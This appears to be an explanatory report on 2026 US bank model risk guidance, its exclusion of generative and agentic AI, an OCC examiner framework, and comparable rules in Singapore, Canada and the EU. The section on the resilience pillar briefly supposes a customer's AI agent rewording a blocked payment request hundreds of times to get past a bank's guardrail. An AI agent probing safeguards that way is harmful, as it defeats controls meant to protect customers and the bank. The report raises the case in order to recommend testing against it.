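The 2011 letter told banks to review each model at least once a year. Under the new guidance, the timing depends on features of the model, such as how often it changes. Validation still generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model first if it limits or closely monitors that use. The old letter said validators should generally have no stake in the result. The new guidance still calls for challengers to be sufficiently independent, but it gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewers'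 place in the organisation. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The definition of model risk is also narrower. In 2011 it covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation, but it now covers only financial ones. If the assistant reveals a neighbour's balance and nobody loses money, the leak may not count as model risk, although privacy law still applies.

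The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. For example, an examiner can't fault a bank merely for skipping outcomes analysis, but could if the omission let the bank run a dangerous system.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." They leave each bank to use its own risk management and governance to decide what controls such tools need. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, concludes that general expectations for banks still apply to these tools.

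The 2011 letter had a similar footnote. It defined a model by its quantitative output and said that approaches outside that definition should still have a rigorous control process. An assistant that writes text arguably always fell outside that definition, so the exclusion may have changed the formal rules less than it seems. It could have a larger effect in practice if banks had been treating their assistants as models.

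In its bulletin, the OCC also promised that a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, would come "in the near future". On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

### A boundary that divides the guardrails

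The exclusion depends on the technology used, so it applies to some parts of the assistant but not to others that do the same job. The agencies define models in general terms, and the following table is one reading of how those terms apply.

| Part of the assistant | Does the 2026 guidance cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Probably | It is a non-generative AI model that turns a message into a score |
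| Language model that applies a written policy | No | It is generative AI |
| Main model | No | It is generative AI |
| Pattern rule for card numbers | No | It is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it |
| $500 payment limit | No | It is a fixed rule too |

If the bank replaces its classifier with a language model that reads the compliance team's policy, the new guardrail falls outside the guidance, even though it checks the same messages and its errors do the same harm. Some classifiers are themselves language models trained to return a single word, and it is unclear whether the guidance covers them. The bank would do better to validate all its guardrails to one internal standard, since it can count their errors in the same way.

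Tools that the guidance excludes can also affect models that it covers. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion essay, describes auditors following data from generative AI tools through credit models into the reserves that banks hold against expected loan losses. If the bank's assistant summarised messages from customers who had lost their jobs, and a credit model used the summaries, anyone validating the credit model would have to check the quality of the summaries.

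### What OCC examiners may ask

The OCC addressed generative AI again on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, the framework for examiners that suggests sorting uses of AI by their consequences. Following an executive order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence" in the framework. AI researchers usually use that term for systems far more capable than people, but the OCC applies it to all the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the framework is not limited to futuristic systems. According to a footnote, it is more applicable to generative and agentic AI because the April guidance already covers other kinds.

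The framework has 16 components, grouped into six pillars. For the hypothetical bank, they suggest questions such as these:

| Pillar | What it covers | Question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | Can the assistant change a phone number? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is unfit | How much could a customer lose in one day? |
| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Which payments need the customer's approval? |
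| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Who can switch off payments at night? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | What do customers use while the assistant is down? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did the guardrail last let a probe through? |

The framework suggests that banks set monitoring metrics and thresholds according to the potential consequences, the system's autonomy and rate of change, and how much its results normally vary. Morrison Foerster explains that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This supports the bank's decision to set a separate limit for severe misses, which its overall miss rate could hide.

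More important uses may need more rigorous, frequent and independent testing. Testing belongs to the assurance pillar, together with documentation, supplier risk, internal audit and independent challenge. Grouping them makes sense because a test result is hard to rely on if nobody recorded the configuration or challenged the choice of test messages.

The resilience pillar includes the risk from outside AI agents that reach a bank through its customer channels, which banks may easily overlook. For example, a customer's own agent could contact the bank's assistant to pay a bill. If the guardrail blocked the request, the agent could reword it and try again hundreds of times in an hour, far more often than most people would. The bank should test whether its limits on repeated attempts work at that rate.

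According to the framework, some principles of model risk management may be "instructive" for generative AI, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. Reasons to adapt it include variable outputs, rapid change, and reliance on models that a supplier keeps updating.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC says the framework creates no supervisory expectations and banks need not assess themselves against it. Examiners also should not treat AI as a separate category of risk or require a separate risk appetite for it.

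Banks would still be unwise to ignore the framework. Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations months earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), and they now have a list of topics to work from. But the framework sets no standards, so the bank itself has to justify why a 2% miss rate is acceptable.

### State examiners

The OCC supervises national banks, but most US banks have a state charter. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of banks by number. Several of the largest banks are national, however. In September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI.

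PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that the state guide covers generative AI. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that, by mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and telling banks and other financial firms more clearly how they should document their use of it. A small state bank may therefore face detailed questions about its chatbot even if the April guidance largely does not apply to it.

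### Singapore, Canada and the European Union

Singapore's AI risk management guidelines, which MAS issued on 7 October 2026, include generative AI. MAS is phasing them in, and the duty to set a risk appetite starts in October 2027. The guidelines are not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's view of the firm's risk. They therefore put more pressure on a bank than US guidance that examiners have promised not to enforce.

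Singapore's banks can also get more practical help from the banking association's March 2026 handbook on guardrails and IMDA's testing guide. A bank that follows both will have a reasonable starting design and a first round of tests, but it still has to set its own error limits and measure how its guardrails perform on its own traffic.

Canada has kept model risk management and broadened its scope. Guideline E-23, from the federal banking supervisor, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI methods and refers to "results", while the US definition refers to quantitative estimates. A written answer about a transfer fee is a result, so Canadian banks would find it hard to argue that an AI assistant is not a model.

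The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its use. For high-risk uses, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, providers must manage risk throughout the system's life, test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, and monitor it after release. An assistant that only explains fees and prepares payments would probably not count as high-risk, but one that helped decide who got a loan probably would. The Act set most of these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. A bank with EU customers should confirm which date applies.

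For an international bank running the same assistant in all these places, the simplest approach would be to build one evidence file that meets the strictest rules, because the tests are much the same and only the legal consequences of skipping them differ.

### Three views of the exclusion

The first view is that a language model is an unusually difficult model, and that banks can adapt their existing methods to generative AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, accepts that recent federal guidance stopped short of rules but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The guidance gives this view some support. Banks have long had to validate models whose suppliers would not reveal the code or data, and the 2026 version repeats that its principles apply to such models. It also allows for missing data, uneven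 risk and urgent use.

A second group thinks the old approach did not fit and that excluding generative AI removed an obstacle. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the 2011 guidance had led banks to invest heavily in regular validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. Industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that people were applying the guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks.

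The American Banker essay on regulatory silence gives the technical case for this view. A traditional credit model takes defined inputs and follows a documented method, so validators can understand it before release. A generative model may change after release, and its users decide what to do with it. The essay concludes that traditional validation before release is "nearly impossible" for such tools. It adds that delay is also risky, because criminals can use AI against a bank without validating it first.

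This last argument is stronger for systems that protect customers from immediate harm. If a bank waits six weeks to release a guardrail against a new scam, customers may lose money every day, whereas the same delay to a customer-service assistant causes only some inconvenience. But the 2026 guidance already lets banks use a model before validation when the need is urgent, so the argument supports a fast route for emergencies better than it supports excluding a whole technology. The essay calls the exclusion a challenge to adapt. It tells banks to know the risk, where the output goes and who is accountable, and does not ask for less control.

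The third view is that the exclusion leaves a gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion essay, agrees that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, but objects that regulators removed the framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI and who challenges the results, so the bank has to write its own answers. The essay also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule, so a bank that relied on the word "guidance" would have misjudged its position. It warns banks against reading the new text as relief.

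The gap matters more if a bank can't pass on its losses. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and the essay reports that suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If the hypothetical bank pays its supplier $30,000 a month, the cap is $360,000. The bank tolerates 36 severe misses a year, which would cost $720,000 at its invented figure of $20,000 each, so the supplier would cover at most half.

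The same essay raises a concern about agents that pass work to one another, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. It describes the 2011 guidance, by contrast, as governing individual models. That is only partly fair, because the 2011 letter also told banks to manage model risk in the aggregate, and the 2026 guidance mentions interactions among models. But neither document explains how to test a chain of agents that decide their next steps as they go.

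Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to close the gap by law. Federal agencies moved in the opposite direction, spending the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The OCC's November framework meets part of the complaint by giving examiners something to work from, but banks still have no standard to meet.

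The three camps agree more than their labels suggest. None of these sources argues that a bank may run an assistant without controls, and both essays reject applying the 2011 guidance rigidly. The camps differ mainly over how much of the old method still works and who should write the rest. Both questions depend on whether anyone can check the outcomes, how often the models change and who controls them.

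### Can anyone check the outcomes?

People who doubt that model risk management suits generative AI can point out that an assistant's answer, unlike a credit forecast, can't be checked against a later event such as a default. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose AI systems.

But outcome checks were incomplete for older models too. A lender sees whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but it never learns whether those it rejected would have repaid. The bank's guardrail has the opposite problem, since staff can read the messages it rejected but can't find most of the violations it accepted. Lenders kept validating their models despite the missing information. The 2011 letter also described all models as uncertain and inaccurate to some degree, so full understanding before release was not the standard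 even then.

Outcomes analysis therefore works well for payments, which staff can compare with the ledger, and for false blocks. It works poorly for misses and worst for the quality of ordinary answers, where the bank has to rely on human judgement and on judge models that make errors too. The first view is right about the guardrail, at least before release, when the validators know the right answers, but the second is more convincing for the main model.

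### How often do the models change?

Chauvin and colleagues found only about one suspected model change per service per year. Because these changes are separate events, a bank can repeat its validation after each one if it knows about them. If a supplier changed its model continuously, any validation would be out of date almost as soon as the bank finished it.

Some suppliers change their models more often. DeepSeek, for example, changed the model behind one name about every eight weeks. If full validation takes six weeks, a bank using that name would spend nearly three-quarters of its time on a version it had not finished validating. An annual review would be almost useless for such a model, but the 2011 letter set a year as the longest interval and called for more frequent reviews where warranted, so a bank could revalidate after every release.

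Other changes are continuous, as customers find new uses and attackers try new wording every day. This is a good reason to shift resources from a single large validation to monitoring. Testing before release is still useful, because a guardrail that misses 15% of known violations on its first day needs fixing regardless of how attacks change later.

### Who controls the model?

Limited control over a bought model is the most serious of the three difficulties. The 2026 guidance suggests that a bank learn about the model's design, development data and performance, then check regularly that it is still accurate and fit for purpose. A bank can check performance from the outside, but it has much less power to make an AI supplier describe the training data, delay an update or keep an old version running.

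Those who think existing practice extends to generative AI can reply that this is a contract problem, since a bank can demand advance notice and the right to test. A large bank may get these terms, but a small one usually has to accept the supplier's. Those who see a gap have the better argument, because a bank cannot fully close it alone. Federal agencies may close part of it with new guidance on suppliers of all kinds. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), published on 13 November, gave the public more time to comment on the draft.

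Until then, the bank can apply the old method most fully to the parts it controls. If it runs its own guardrail, it can freeze the version, test it before every change and return to the previous one within minutes. Renting the guardrail from the main model's supplier means that one unannounced update could change both the assistant's answers and the check on them.
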